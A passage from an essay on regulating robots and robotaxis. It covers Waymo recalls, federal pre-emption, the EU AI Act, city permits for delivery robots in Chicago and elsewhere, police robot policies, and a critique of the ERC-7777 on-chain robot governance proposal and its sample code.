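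Waymo had used the same kind of remedy in the spring for software that could let its cars drive into standing water. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) describes tighter weather limits and updated maps as an "interim remedy" while the company worked on a permanent one. NHTSA told Waymo to add the final repair to its report and to follow up with eight quarterly reports and three annual ones.

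In both cases Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars may drive themselves, much as California's DMV does when it restricts a permit, but in its recalls Waymo chose the limits itself. California's freeway ban came the week before the recall filing. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, though California had no power to require this outside the state. The recall didn't cause the nationwide pause, but it was valuable because it turned the pause into a remedy that a federal agency can supervise.

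### Who would lose power if Congress acted

States can judge how well driverless cars drive partly because no federal standard yet defines how well a car must drive itself. The pre-emption clause of the U.S. Code sets out when federal safety standards displace state ones. Once a federal standard is in effect, a state may keep its own standard for the "same aspect of performance" only if the two are identical.

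That may change without a new law. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* announced the federal strategy of 3 September 2026, which promises the first safety standards for "automated vehicle competency". Depending on how officials write them, these standards could displace California's judgement of whether a company's software is safe enough. The state would have a much better case for keeping its rules on insurance, remote staff and passenger service, because these are about running a fleet.

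A U.S. House committee discussed a draft of the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* in January. Under the draft, manufacturers would write a safety case and submit it to NHTSA, but could certify it themselves, according to Smart Cities Dive. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes the draft's pre-emption clause, which would stop states from prohibiting the manufacture, sale or import of an automated vehicle "in whole or in part" if the manufacturer has developed a safety case.

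Lawyers could dispute what that leaves to the states. The quoted words cover making and selling vehicles, and Waymo mostly runs its own, so a state could argue that its operating permits remain valid. A manufacturer could reply that nobody will buy a car they can't get a permit to operate, so refusing a permit prohibits its sale "in part". If the manufacturer won, a safety case that no official had approved could override one that California's DMV had reviewed and found inadequate.

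A House subcommittee split on party lines over the bill, as Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* reports. By June the full committee had passed a vehicle-safety bill without any major driverless provisions, while a separate transportation bill, BUILD America 250, dealt with automated commercial vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In mid-November, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) described a campaign against the new transportation bill. California's freeway order that month shows that the states still had their powers.

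### The European Union's route through product law

The EU also treats robots as products, but requires more before they go on sale. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Robots qualify mainly under Article 6(1), which sets two conditions. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

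A second route to the high-risk category covers a list of sensitive uses. A police patrol robot, for example, could be high-risk because it identifies people remotely by their faces, regardless of its mechanical design. Eide and Holt (2026) say in *ARC*, a proposal for certifying robots, that working near people or in healthcare does not by itself make a robot high-risk, and the text of Article 6 supports this.

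Most robots are covered by product law on machinery. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive. The new regulation requires outside assessment where machine-learning software with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function.

A delivery robot might navigate with a neural network but have a conventional laser sensor that cuts the motors when anything comes too close. In that case the network may not count as a safety component, and the robot could fall outside the high-risk category. The robot is much more likely to be high-risk if the network itself decides when to stop for a pedestrian. Manufacturers can also argue about whether a network that no longer learns after sale is "self-evolving".

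EU vehicle-approval law covers robotaxis, so the AI Act's ordinary high-risk duties don't apply to them directly. But the EU must take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A button that simply froze the wheels would not always satisfy this, as the collision with Mark Chaney's scooter in West Hollywood showed. Article 14 applies to overseers whom the operator appoints, and gives a bystander or a police officer no right to press the button. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to let a remote supervisor stop them or move them to a safe position.

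Outside control comes from national market surveillance authorities, the officials who check products on sale. Under the AI Act they can demand a system's technical documentation and its training and test data. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and other ways of checking have failed. If a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, they can give the company up to 15 working days to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. If the company does nothing, they can ban or restrict the system in their own country.

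Anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act may complain to these authorities, who must take the complaint into account, but the complainant has no guarantee of a ruling. Complainants also have trouble getting evidence. The Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions, and this data must be kept for one year, but only so that an authority can check whether the machine complies. The rule does not give an injured pedestrian a right to the data.

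On paper, these authorities can order a stop more easily than NHTSA can. Nobody yet knows how they will use the AI Act's powers on robots, because the dates for applying its rules keep changing. The Act as passed would have applied its high-risk rules to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In 2026 both the European Parliament and the member states backed a delay to 2 August 2028, and the negotiations also considered a demand from machinery makers that the Machinery Regulation contain the AI requirements for their products. Under that arrangement, a delivery robot's maker would meet duties like those in Article 14 through machinery law.

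### The case for a robotics commission

American product law divides robots by use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration covers vehicles made mainly for public roads, the Food and Drug Administration reviews surgical robots, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates drones, and workplace-safety inspectors oversee employers who use robots in warehouses. A sidewalk delivery robot probably isn't a motor vehicle under federal law, and a pedestrian hit by one has no obvious federal agency to contact.

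Ryan Calo, a law professor, argued in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) that the deeper problem is a lack of expertise. Each agency deals with robots as a side issue in its own field and has to learn about them alone. When drivers complained that their Toyotas were accelerating by themselves, for example, federal transport officials had to ask NASA's engineers to examine the electronics.

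Calo's proposal was modest for a federal commission. The commission would hire engineers, fund research, bring together industry and government, and advise agencies, legislators and courts. He did not propose that it take over regulating cars, drones or surgical robots.

In the school-bus case, such a commission could have helped NHTSA interpret the paths that Waymo's software had planned and ask whether the update dealt with every reason a car might pass a bus. NHTSA had ample power to demand data, yet it was still asking whether the repair worked a year after Waymo installed it. Better engineers might have shortened that year, though they might have made little difference if the delay came from too few staff or slow answers. The public record doesn't show what caused the delay.

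An advisory commission could not have compelled Waymo to hand over video, ruled on Austin's complaint or kept the cars away from schools. Calo's plan would strengthen the authorities that can do these things, but it wouldn't help much in places where no such authority exists, such as sidewalks.

### Why a new agency may not be enough

In *Institutional Options for Robot Governance*, Aaron Mannes, a policy fellow working with the US Department of Homeland Security, takes up Calo's argument and compares a stand-alone agency with arrangements in the federal departments, the White House and Congress, many of which could coexist. He identifies four jobs for government: research, regulation, crisis management and adjusting to broad social change. An institution that does one of these well may do another badly; officials who are good at funding research over ten years, for example, may not be good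 at responding when a thousand robotaxis stall.

Mannes relies heavily on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who found that agencies value their autonomy and avoid tasks unlike the ones they already do. If Congress told NHTSA to oversee sidewalk robots, the agency might treat them as a distraction from cars. Coordination among several agencies is slow, blurs responsibility and requires the scarce attention of senior officials.

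Mannes also does not think that merging agencies solves this. The Department of Homeland Security combined several agencies to prevent terrorism, although some of them, such as the Coast Guard, had many other duties. He thinks most truly complex problems involve agencies that no single authority could absorb.

He also points out that overlap can be useful, like backup systems on an aircraft. The Waymo cases support him. Austin's school district kept counting violations after the company had announced a repair, and California restricted freeway driving before the federal recall. Under a single national authority, both warnings might have waited in the same queue. But overlap also means the operator has to answer to several bodies that may want different things.

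### Permission for one robot, one task and one site

Eide and Holt, of the robotics company Wybe Labs, published their proposal in September 2026. Their complaint is a different one, that companies treat proof that a robot can do a job as permission to do it. They would separate the two with three layers of checks that make up Autonomous Robotics Compliance (ARC).

| Layer | Question | Who answers it |
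| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Does the AI model respect physical safety limits? | An AI laboratory or a group that runs benchmarks |
| System | Does the complete robot have the abilities that this kind of work needs? | An independent accredited body |
| Operation | May this robot do this kind of task at this site? | The site's operator and a named responsible person |

In the third layer, each permission covers one robot, one class of task and one site. The same robot could work almost unsupervised in a warehouse but need close supervision in a care home. Physical help for a patient always requires live supervision, however capable the robot is. A robot that keeps learning on the job also faces limits on how independently it may work.

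Eide and Holt give the invented example of a robot that delivers meals in a care home. Its weighted average score is 857, but it scores only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the minimum of 750. It therefore gets a conditional result and starts under supervision. Among other conditions, before it can work more independently it needs at least 400 supervised hours at the site, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, and no unresolved near-miss or injury.

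That allows one intervention in 400 hours, which is too few to judge reliably whether a robot meets the limit. If interventions happen at random, a robot that needs them twice as often as the limit allows would still have about a 40% chance of passing a 400-hour trial. Eide and Holt say that they have not tested their thresholds and that these should change as evidence comes in.

ARC is much quicker to stop a robot than NHTSA is, and nobody has to prove a design defect first. A near-miss or minor injury automatically suspends the permission, and an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it.

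But these rules work only if somebody records the near-miss, and the third layer depends on the site's operator to do so. A care home that has paid for a robot and cut its night staff has an obvious reason to call a near-miss a minor deviation, which is logged but doesn't trigger a suspension. Eide and Holt leave open who may issue, suspend, revoke and audit the credentials, though they suggest candidates ranging from private bodies to national regulators. Until somebody settles that, ARC is a detailed scheme for internal oversight. It also describes no appeal for a resident who wants the robot removed or an operator who disputes a suspension.

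The proposal's three environments are controlled industrial sites, certified institutions and private homes. A public sidewalk is none of these, so the proposal would need new categories before it could help a pedestrian.

### Surgery, roads and warehouses

A common objection to a robot agency is that robots differ too much for one regulator to judge. A patient may accept a serious risk from a surgical robot because the operation could save her life, while a pedestrian gets no benefit from a passing delivery robot. Evidence about the surgical robot comes from clinical outcomes, while evidence about the delivery robot comes from miles travelled, near-misses and crowd behaviour. An agency covering all robots would need separate medical, road and warehouse divisions, and would end up rebuilding the agencies it was meant to improve on.

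This is a good argument against giving one body the power to approve every robot. ARC's design partly reflects it, since the second layer already has separate tests for healthcare, administration and industry. The argument mostly doesn't apply to Calo's commission, which would leave approval with the bodies that already handle it.

The objection is much weaker against a shared investigator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) already investigates accidents involving aircraft, trains, ships, pipelines and cars, because preserving evidence and reconstructing events take similar skills in each. It is also examining the school-bus incidents in Austin, with Waymo and the school district as parties to the investigation, and intends to issue safety recommendations. A similar investigator for robots could look into a collision on a sidewalk or a fall in a care home, and publish its findings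 for whoever has to decide how to respond.

Congress would have to give the proposed robot agency the power to compel evidence, which an advisory commission lacks. Even then, the agency could only make recommendations, so each kind of robot would still need an authority that can order it to stop. Driverless cars have such an authority in the states that license them. For sidewalk robots, it would most likely be the city.

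## City and local control of robots in public space

Sidewalk robots use land that somebody already manages. The city repairs the surface, decides where cafés may put their tables and hears complaints when a van blocks a wheelchair ramp. An office building's owner can turn away a robot from the lobby, just as they can turn away a salesman. Supporters of local control think these arrangements should cover robots too, because the people who run a place know who uses it. A national agency can judge whether a robot's brakes work, but it probably doesn't know that the only route from a certain bus stop to the dialysis clinic is a sidewalk four feet wide.

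Local control also comes closer to consent. Pedestrians elect the council that lets a delivery company in, and they can vote that council out.

### Matching a robot to existing powers

In Issues in Science and Technology, Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews turn this view into a method for officials. They think "robot" is too broad a category for one policy, much as no single vehicle policy could cover bikes, forklifts and 18-wheelers. Officials should instead ask what kind of space a robot occupies, what kind of interactions it creates and what infrastructure it depends on. The answers help them identify which powers the city or somebody else already has, and where nobody has any.

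For space, they divide a city block into four layers.

| Layer | Typical robots | Who already has power, and how |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private interiors | Robot vacuums, surgical robots | Product-safety regulators and courts; for building systems, also inspectors and insurers |
| Semipublic spaces, such as malls, campuses and subway platforms | Security robots, campus delivery robots | The institution that controls access and sets the house rules |
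| Public rights-of-way | Delivery robots, robotaxis | Cities and states, through traffic law, permits, liability and disability-access law |
| Airspace | Delivery drones | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for flight; cities for noise and launch sites |

Robots are easiest to regulate inside private buildings. When owners automated their heating and security systems in the 1970s and 1980s, building codes and fire inspections already covered the buildings. Moe and Andrews think indoor robots may similarly need few new laws.

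In semipublic spaces, the institution's permission may not be enough. New York's police department tested security robots on subway platforms in 2023, and people could not see why the robots were better than cameras or what would happen to the footage. Controlling a space also does not guarantee power over the robots in it, as the university in Charlotte found when it asked Starship for operating data.

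Cities have less control over drones than over other robots, because the FAA's authority displaces most local control of flight. They can still regulate drone operations on the ground. Princeton, Texas, for example, has used local ordinances to set the operating hours of drone delivery hubs.

Robots in public may interact with one person or a whole crowd. People who wear robotic exoskeletons have consented to them, usually on a doctor's advice, and medical-device law covers the product. Delivery robots and robotaxis move among strangers, but right-of-way law was written for encounters between people. No existing rule specifies how a robot should yield to a pedestrian or signal that it is about to. A draft international standard, ISO 4448, covers some of this, including how robots stand aside and how operators report incidents. It has no legal force in the United States, but a city could require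 compliance as a permit condition. For robots that film crowds, the closest models are the laws on police body cameras and biometric data.

The infrastructure question is how far a failure can spread. A broken robot vacuum affects one household, but hospital delivery robots often share a Wi-Fi network with patient records, so trouble in one system can reach the other. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars depended on traffic signals, mobile networks and a small remote staff, and people had to retrieve 64 cars by hand. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called this an "operational management failure". He and Missy Cummings of George Mason University want robotaxi companies to be required to get another permit once their fleets pass a certain size. Moe and Andrews suggest backup requirements like those for phone companies.

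They also list steps that a city can take without new state or federal authority. It can use its contracts and permits to require incident reporting, accessibility audits, disclosure of remote staffing and limits on data. It can name one official to handle robot incidents, publish a register of authorised fleets and set up a direct line between operators and emergency services. It can also publish what it learns so that other cities can build on it.

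These questions are useful to an official who thinks she has no power over robots, but they don't settle whether her city should admit robots. Two cities could find that they have the same powers and reach opposite decisions.

### Who public space is for

The law professor Kristen Thomasen argues in *Robots, Regulation, and the Changing Nature of Public Space* that decisions about robots in public space change the space itself. A space is more public when more people can reach and use it. A robotic walker that steers its user around obstacles could open a square to someone who now avoids it. A fleet of delivery robots could make the same square harder to cross, film everyone in it and turn part of it into a company's workplace.

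Thomasen's main point is that laws about robots also allocate space among people. A rule that protects robots from damage, or makes room for them, may restrict what people could previously do in that space. In her clearest example, the FAA barred protesters and some journalists from flying drones to watch the police during protests, but let the police fly them to watch the protesters.

She asks regulators never to put a robot's entry into a public space ahead of people's access to that space and use of it. Where a robot makes a space more accessible, she asks them to take care not to give some people better access than others. She also wants lawmakers to reject the argument that public space, because it is public, must be open to anyone's robots.

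On this view, a city may turn away a robot that has never injured anyone simply because it blocks a wheelchair ramp. But the first principle is less decisive when some people need the robot. A woman who can't leave her flat, for example, may depend on robot deliveries even though she isn't using the sidewalk. A wheelchair user whom the robot forces into the road should take priority over her, but "never" is too strict when a healthy pedestrian only has to take one step sideways.

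### What cities put in their permits

Los Angeles regulates delivery robots much as it does scooters and street vendors. It limits their speed and weight, and requires insurance, accessible signage and data sharing. *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021), issued by the city's transport department (LADOT), lets the city end a permit at any time and gives the operator ten business days to remove its whole fleet. The city can also suspend or revoke a permit if the operator breaks the rules. California's DMV cannot end a robotaxi permit at will. Ten business days is a reasonable deadline for closing a business, but it is a long time to leave a dangerous robot on the street, so in an emergency the city would need to suspend the permit quickly or get the company to cooperate.

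San Francisco went further in 2017, limiting each company to three robots and the whole city to nine. The robots could travel at no more than three miles per hour, only in areas with few pedestrians and with a person close by. A cap like this limits the harm from a shared software fault even if no city official understands the software, but it also makes a commercial service nearly impossible.

Speed matters more than weight in these limits because the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed. Since 2020, Pennsylvania has allowed robots weighing up to 550 pounds without cargo to travel at up to 12 mph on sidewalks. A 550-pound robot at 12 mph carries roughly 30 times the energy of a 100-pound robot at 5 mph. The extra weight accounts for a factor of 5.5 and the extra speed for almost 6.

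Other cities limit how long robots may operate. Culver City, which is almost surrounded by Los Angeles, approved a one-year pilot on 10 August 2026. Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026) reports a Coco Robotics representative's view that a "two-ton car" is far too large for carrying one burrito less than a mile. This is the best argument for delivery robots, and a pilot could test it, but only if the city finds out how many car trips the robots replace, since some orders would otherwise have been delivered by bicycle or not placed at all.

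Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson have banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes. A city can enforce a ban at little expense and without engineers, but it gives up any help the robots might offer people who struggle to leave home. Vancouver may not even run a trial. *Restoring Vancouver's Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City* (Maloney, 2026), a motion for a council committee meeting on 18 November 2026, proposed dropping the city's work on a food-delivery pilot. The councillor objected to the privatisation of public space, barriers to accessibility and the effect on local jobs, and a low crash rate would not resolve any of these concerns.

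### The dispute in Chicago

Chicago's city council approved a pilot in September 2022 for small delivery robots that use sidewalks and crosswalks near the restaurants they serve, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022). Each company needs an "emerging business" permit, which the city gives to unusual businesses that its ordinary licences don't cover and that may put the public at risk.

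These permits last two years and are supposed to be non-renewable (McDevitt, 2025, *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*). In May 2025, when Coco's permit was about to expire, an alderman proposed renewing it for two more years and letting the robots carry advertising. The licensing department said that it and the company needed more time to test the business. The pilot now ends in May 2027 unless the council acts.

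Coco started in two neighbourhoods west of downtown Chicago in December 2024. Serve followed in September 2025 with a delivery area of 14 neighbourhoods, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). Josh Robertson met one of the robots while walking with his family. In CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*, he says that as a *Star Wars* fan he was pleased at first, but then his family had to jump out of its way on the sidewalk. He started a petition to pause the pilot until the city had published its findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules.

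The petition had more than 2,350 signatures by 8 December 2025 and more than 4,300 by mid-April 2026. It also invited people to report incidents. Most reports described obstruction, such as a robot stopped in the middle of a crosswalk, and some described collisions. Anthony Jonas walked around a corner into a robot, hit his eyelid on its visibility flag, and needed stitches.

By that December, residents had submitted over 350 incident reports to the petition. In all of 2025, the two companies reported only a handful of safety incidents in almost 30,000 miles, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. Both the residents and the companies may be reporting honestly. The permits require the companies to report injuries, and a robot parked across a ramp may injure nobody. The petition's reports come from people who looked for somewhere to complain,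 and nobody seems to have checked them independently. The city's transport department said one purpose of the pilot was to learn whether the robots inconvenience people on sidewalks, but the city can't learn that from the companies' injury reports. The complaint category it added to 311 could produce a better count.

In February 2026 Daniel La Spata, alderman of the 1st Ward, blocked any further robot expansion there after most of the residents who answered his survey opposed it. *You've Been Served* (Wilkins) states, "There is no appetite for expansion." Coco kept the small area it already served.

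Delivery robots shattered two bus shelters in Chicago within a week. A Serve robot drove into the glass side of one on a Sunday, and a Coco robot hit another on the Tuesday. Coco said it had never had such a collision in more than a million miles of deliveries. The Chicago Sun-Times reported that Serve's robots mostly drive themselves, while a person always monitors Coco's. Human monitoring therefore did not prevent the second crash. The city made the companies responsible for the repairs, and workers had replaced the glass by Wednesday morning. City officials were less able to explain the crashes. They said they were in contact with both companies to understand what had happened, while Coco conducted an "internal investigation". Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what worked and what needed to improve.

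At the end of August, a group of Coco robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that, according to the company, several had rerouted at once as they left their station. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* describes lawsuits filed in October claiming that the companies violated people's biometric privacy through the robots' cameras.

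Serve Robotics continued to expand in Chicago in early December 2026, adding Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield on the South Side, areas with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*. The 1st Ward's alderman surveyed residents and said no to the robots, but the petition for a citywide pause has not succeeded.

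The expiry date may still give opponents their best chance of ending the service. In most cities, opponents must win a vote to remove a service, but Chicago's pilot will end unless the council acts by May 2027. This puts the burden of proof on the companies, as California's licensing rules do, though Chicago does not require a safety case. Aldermen will need better evidence than they have had so far, including what caused the shelter crashes and how many car trips the robots have replaced.

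### An industry-backed alternative to bans

MassRobotics, a Boston non-profit that represents the robotics industry, worries that cities will keep setting different rules and banning robots after each bad accident. It held a workshop in September 2025 and published recommendations in 2026 with the federal measurement agency NIST, the standards body ASTM International and the Urban Robotics Foundation.

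They recommend that every robot be registered and carry visible identification, and that safety rules specify results instead of particular designs. Operators would report incidents in a standard form, supported by limited "black box" data. Operating rules would vary by place, time of day and crowding. Emergency workers should be able to identify a robot quickly, judge its condition and intervene.

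The group's companies would gain from consistent rules, so it predictably dislikes bans. It still concedes that bystanders have not agreed to deal with robots and that "the burden of adaptation must fall on the robot", which is close to Thomasen's first principle. Registration would also have helped the witness in Jersey City, who had to photograph a robot while blocking its path.

The recommendations on data are less generous. The group wants incident reporting modelled on aviation, so that companies learn from one another's mistakes. That works well for preventing accidents, but a person hurt in a collision needs the record of that collision, and it matters a great deal who decides what "limited" data means. The proposals are still open to comment and are not binding until a city or state adopts them.

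### When the police run the robot

When a robot belongs to the police, they are its operator, and somebody else has to check on them.

The Policing Project, at New York University's law school, proposes that public regulation should specify what police may use robots for. A department could not decide for itself to use a robot bought for bomb disposal to patrol a park. It also could not reuse data for a purpose the rules do not authorise.

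For each deployment, the department would disclose what the robot did, the type of incident, the data collected and how the incident ended. It would normally announce in advance where patrol robots will go and why, because sending robots to one neighbourhood and officers to another may be discriminatory, and a robot outside a mosque or a protest may scare people away. Human operators would decide where to send a robot and how it deals with people, and a system would automatically log their commands. The robot could steer around obstacles by itself. An attorney general or inspector general would carry out routine audits. People harmed by a breach might be able to sue, or an independent body might get the power to provide redress.

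The project also wants manufacturers to be able to disable robots that a department uses illegally. This could stop a robot quickly, but a company may hesitate to switch off its own customer's equipment. An outside authority should at least be able to order the company to do so.

California law requires an elected body to approve a police department's policy on military-style equipment at a public meeting. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a policy that let police use remotely controlled robots to kill in extreme circumstances. Dallas police had already killed a gunman with a robot carrying explosives in 2016. Protests followed the San Francisco vote, and a week later the board barred lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. The public meeting let opponents see the policy and get it changed before anyone used it, though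 it did not guarantee a careful decision the first time.

Atlanta debated a similar limit in October 2026. Council member Liliana Bakhtiari's H.A.L.T. Act, short for Human Authority over Lethal Technology (WSB-TV, 2026, *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate*), would stop the city's police from acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight (Abusaid, 2026, *‘Robots with guns’*). The council took up the act in a heated session on 19 October. *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that the council put a stop to armed robots. The phrase "without human oversight" will need careful reading, because an officer chose every action of the Dallas robot and a ban limited to machines that act alone might not have covered it.

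### Patchwork rules, thin staff and state override

A delivery robot that crosses from Culver City into Los Angeles needs permission from both cities and may have to meet two sets of conditions within a mile. A large company can hire people to handle this, but a start-up may not be able to. Some variation is useful because downtown and suburban sidewalks differ, and cities can learn from each other's results if they record the same things. If one city records injuries and another records blocked ramps, neither can tell which has the safer robots. Shared incident definitions and a common data format would remove much of the burden of differing rules, and each council could still refuse permission.

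Few cities would have the expertise to interpret a safety case or the data that NHTSA demands from robotaxi companies. Most can enforce a speed limit, count blocked ramps and fine a company for broken glass, which covers many of the complaints in Chicago. To investigate a software fault, they would need help from a state, a university or a shared investigator of robot accidents. Permit fees could pay for some of that help.

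A state can also take the decision away from a city. San Francisco objected to the expansion of paid robotaxi services in 2023, and the state approved it anyway. In September 2026, San Diego's council passed a resolution calling for local control (The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Driverless taxis had recently made headlines for getting in the way of first responders (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). Emergency officials in California can temporarily order the cars out of an area, but the council's resolution does not let San Diego refuse the service.

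Since 2017, Texas law has barred cities from regulating how automated vehicles operate. Austin could ticket a Waymo car for passing a school bus, but it could not make the company keep its fleet away from schools at the start and end of the day, so the school district had to ask Waymo to do so.

Officials within a city can also disagree. Minneapolis's council passed an ordinance that would have required a human monitor in driverless vehicles, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. An attempt to override the veto failed on a 7–5 vote in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. A company that wants to operate across a region has reason to fear that its permission will depend on one or two votes in each city.

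Cars cross city boundaries all the time and need the same rules on both sides, which is a good argument for state control. The argument is much weaker for a robot that carries dinner less than a mile at walking pace. Texas lets its cities regulate delivery robots in ways that don't conflict with state law. But the state allows these robots to travel at 10 mph on sidewalks, so a city that wanted a limit of 5 mph might have to defend it in court.

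## On-chain governance: rules and penalties in smart contracts

When a company moves a delivery robot to another city or country, no public record of the robot's past behaviour has to go with it. On-chain governance would store each robot's identity, rules and record on a public blockchain that works the same way everywhere. Smart contracts would enforce the rules in place of a legal authority.

The main proposals for robots come from three organisations that work together. OpenMind, a San Francisco start-up, makes open-source software for robots. The Fabric Foundation oversees a network, with its own crypto token, for registering robots and paying for their work. Symbiotic makes software that lets people post money as security for a promise. Their publications show what they propose, but all three gain if others adopt their systems, so the publications are poor evidence that the systems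 work.

### The case for a public ledger

People can check strangers by looking up an Uber driver's rating or relying on a school district to have vetted a teacher. Liphardt (2025), in *How do you trust a robot you’ve never met?*, points out that nothing like this exists for robots. Jan Liphardt, OpenMind's founder and chief executive and a bioengineering professor at Stanford, proposes making the rules public and giving robots a history that anyone can check. Coinone's *패브릭 파운데이션(ROBO)* (2026), a Korean crypto exchange's summary of the Fabric project, lists what the world needs to know about a robot: which one it is, who controls it, what it has permission to do and how it has performed.

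A ledger could also help where companies control their own logs. In Tallinn, Starship's defence relies on telemetry from its own robot. If the robot had published a short digital fingerprint of its log to a blockchain every minute, police could compare the telemetry with the fingerprints and detect any entry altered since the collision. The company would not have to publish the log itself.

A smart contract that already held the operator's money could also pay a victim within minutes of a finding in her favour. Symbiotic (2025) argues that insurance claims are expensive, slow and subjective, and that governments have long lagged behind technology.

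When a robot hits someone, a court needs to know where the collision happened, which is usually easy to establish. It rarely needs to know where the robot came from. This weakens the argument in *ERC-7777* (Liphardt, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) that human law suits robots badly because it assigns people to a set of rules by birthplace, and a robot has no birthplace in the usual sense. A robot that moves between countries does need a record that moves with it, but creating one is a much smaller task than creating a new legal system.

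### An identity and a rulebook for each robot

ERC-7777 (Ethereum Request for Comment 7777) is OpenMind's proposed standard for robots on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. Developers can choose whether to follow it. The standard defines an identity contract, which represents one robot, and a charter contract, which holds a set of rules and a list of the humans and robots that have joined.

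The identity contract records the robot's manufacturer, operator, model and serial number, along with a public key. The matching private key is meant to stay in a secure chip inside the robot. To check a robot's identity, someone gets an unpredictable number, called a "challenge", from the contract. The chip signs the number with the private key, and the contract checks the signature with the public key. Each challenge works only once, so an impostor can't reuse a recorded answer.

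With a suitable phone app, a bystander on a sidewalk could learn the names of a robot's manufacturer and operator, if the robot's software answered challenges from strangers.

The record also has space for two signatures of the robot's software, an original one and a recent one. California lets an operator replace its driving software without approval. A public signature would show that the software had changed, but not what the new version did differently.

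The contracts store rules as ordinary sentences, such as the standard's example, "A robot must keep a 1m distance from humans." A smart contract can check that two copies of that sentence match, but it can't interpret the sentence. In West Hollywood, Serve's robot stopped and Mark Chaney's scooter closed the remaining distance. If the one-metre rule had applied, somebody would have had to decide whether the robot had broken it, and the standard doesn't specify who.

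A robot joins a charter by agreeing to its rules. The charter's code must check that the robot complies with them before it joins and before it leaves, so a robot that has broken a rule shouldn't be able to escape by leaving. Membership is optional. In the forum discussion of the proposal, Liphardt and colleagues suggest that robots could join voluntarily or because a business partner insists on it. They also suggest copying national laws into charters, though they admit that this is "easier said than done" for something as long and changeable as the US tax code. Another participant warns that owners may be legally safer if they don't identify their machines as machines. If so, only the most careful operators will register.

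ERC-7777 dates from September 2024. In December 2025 it was still at the "Review" stage, two steps short of "Final". The last activity in its thread on Ethereum Magicians, the forum where developers discuss such proposals, was on 17 November 2024.

### What the sample code does

Ethereum publishes the standard with sample code for both contracts, and the code does much less than the text around it suggests.

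Only the owner of a robot's identity contract can record whether the robot has complied with a rule, so a police officer, a city or an injured pedestrian can't make an entry. The owner could well be the robot's operator.

Even an honest entry has no effect. When a charter needs to know whether a robot complies, it runs a function called `checkCompliance`, which consists of this:

```
if (!robotRules[rule]) {
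    revert RuleNotAgreed(rule);
}
return true;
```

The function stops with an error if the robot has not agreed to the rule, and otherwise returns "true". Suppose a robot agrees to keep one metre away from people, then knocks somebody over, and its owner records the breach. The function still returns "true", so the robot can join another charter or leave the one whose rule it broke. A person could look up the recorded status through a separate function, but the charter never uses that function.

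There are other gaps:

- Applicants declare for themselves whether they are human or robot, and the code assumes that humans comply. An operator could register its robot as a human and skip the check.
- Joining a charter doesn't involve the hardware challenge. The charter has a function for this, but no other part of the code calls it, and it only confirms that a challenge exists, without looking at the robot's answer.
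- Anyone can take a robot out of a charter, because the identity contract's function for leaving has no restriction on who may use it.

A charter can also be paused, which prevents anyone from joining or leaving it and prevents its owner from changing the rules, but the robots keep moving. If an official paused a charter after a crash, this would only keep the robot enrolled as a member, and `checkCompliance` would still return "true" for it.

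All this is sample code, version 0.0.1, and it won't compile as printed because it uses undeclared variables. A developer could write a much better contract to the same specification, in which a recorded breach has an effect and a regulator makes the entries. Liphardt and colleagues wrote in the forum that they expect most of the real checks to happen off the blockchain, because on-chain checks can be too complex or expensive, and that a "trusted updater" other than the owner could enter the results. That would fix the worst fault, but the accountability would then come from the updater, and the blockchain would mainly store the updater's records.

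### Rules in a robot's prompt

OpenMind has tried out on-chain rules in real robots. *A Paragraph is All It Takes* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with a four-legged Unitree Go2 that was instructed to behave like a friendly dog. One AI model described the camera's view in writing, and another transcribed what the microphone picked up. About once a second, the software combined these into a short text. A large language model received that text, along with rules the robot had downloaded from an ERC-7777 contract, and chose the robot's next action, such as "turn left" or "stretch".

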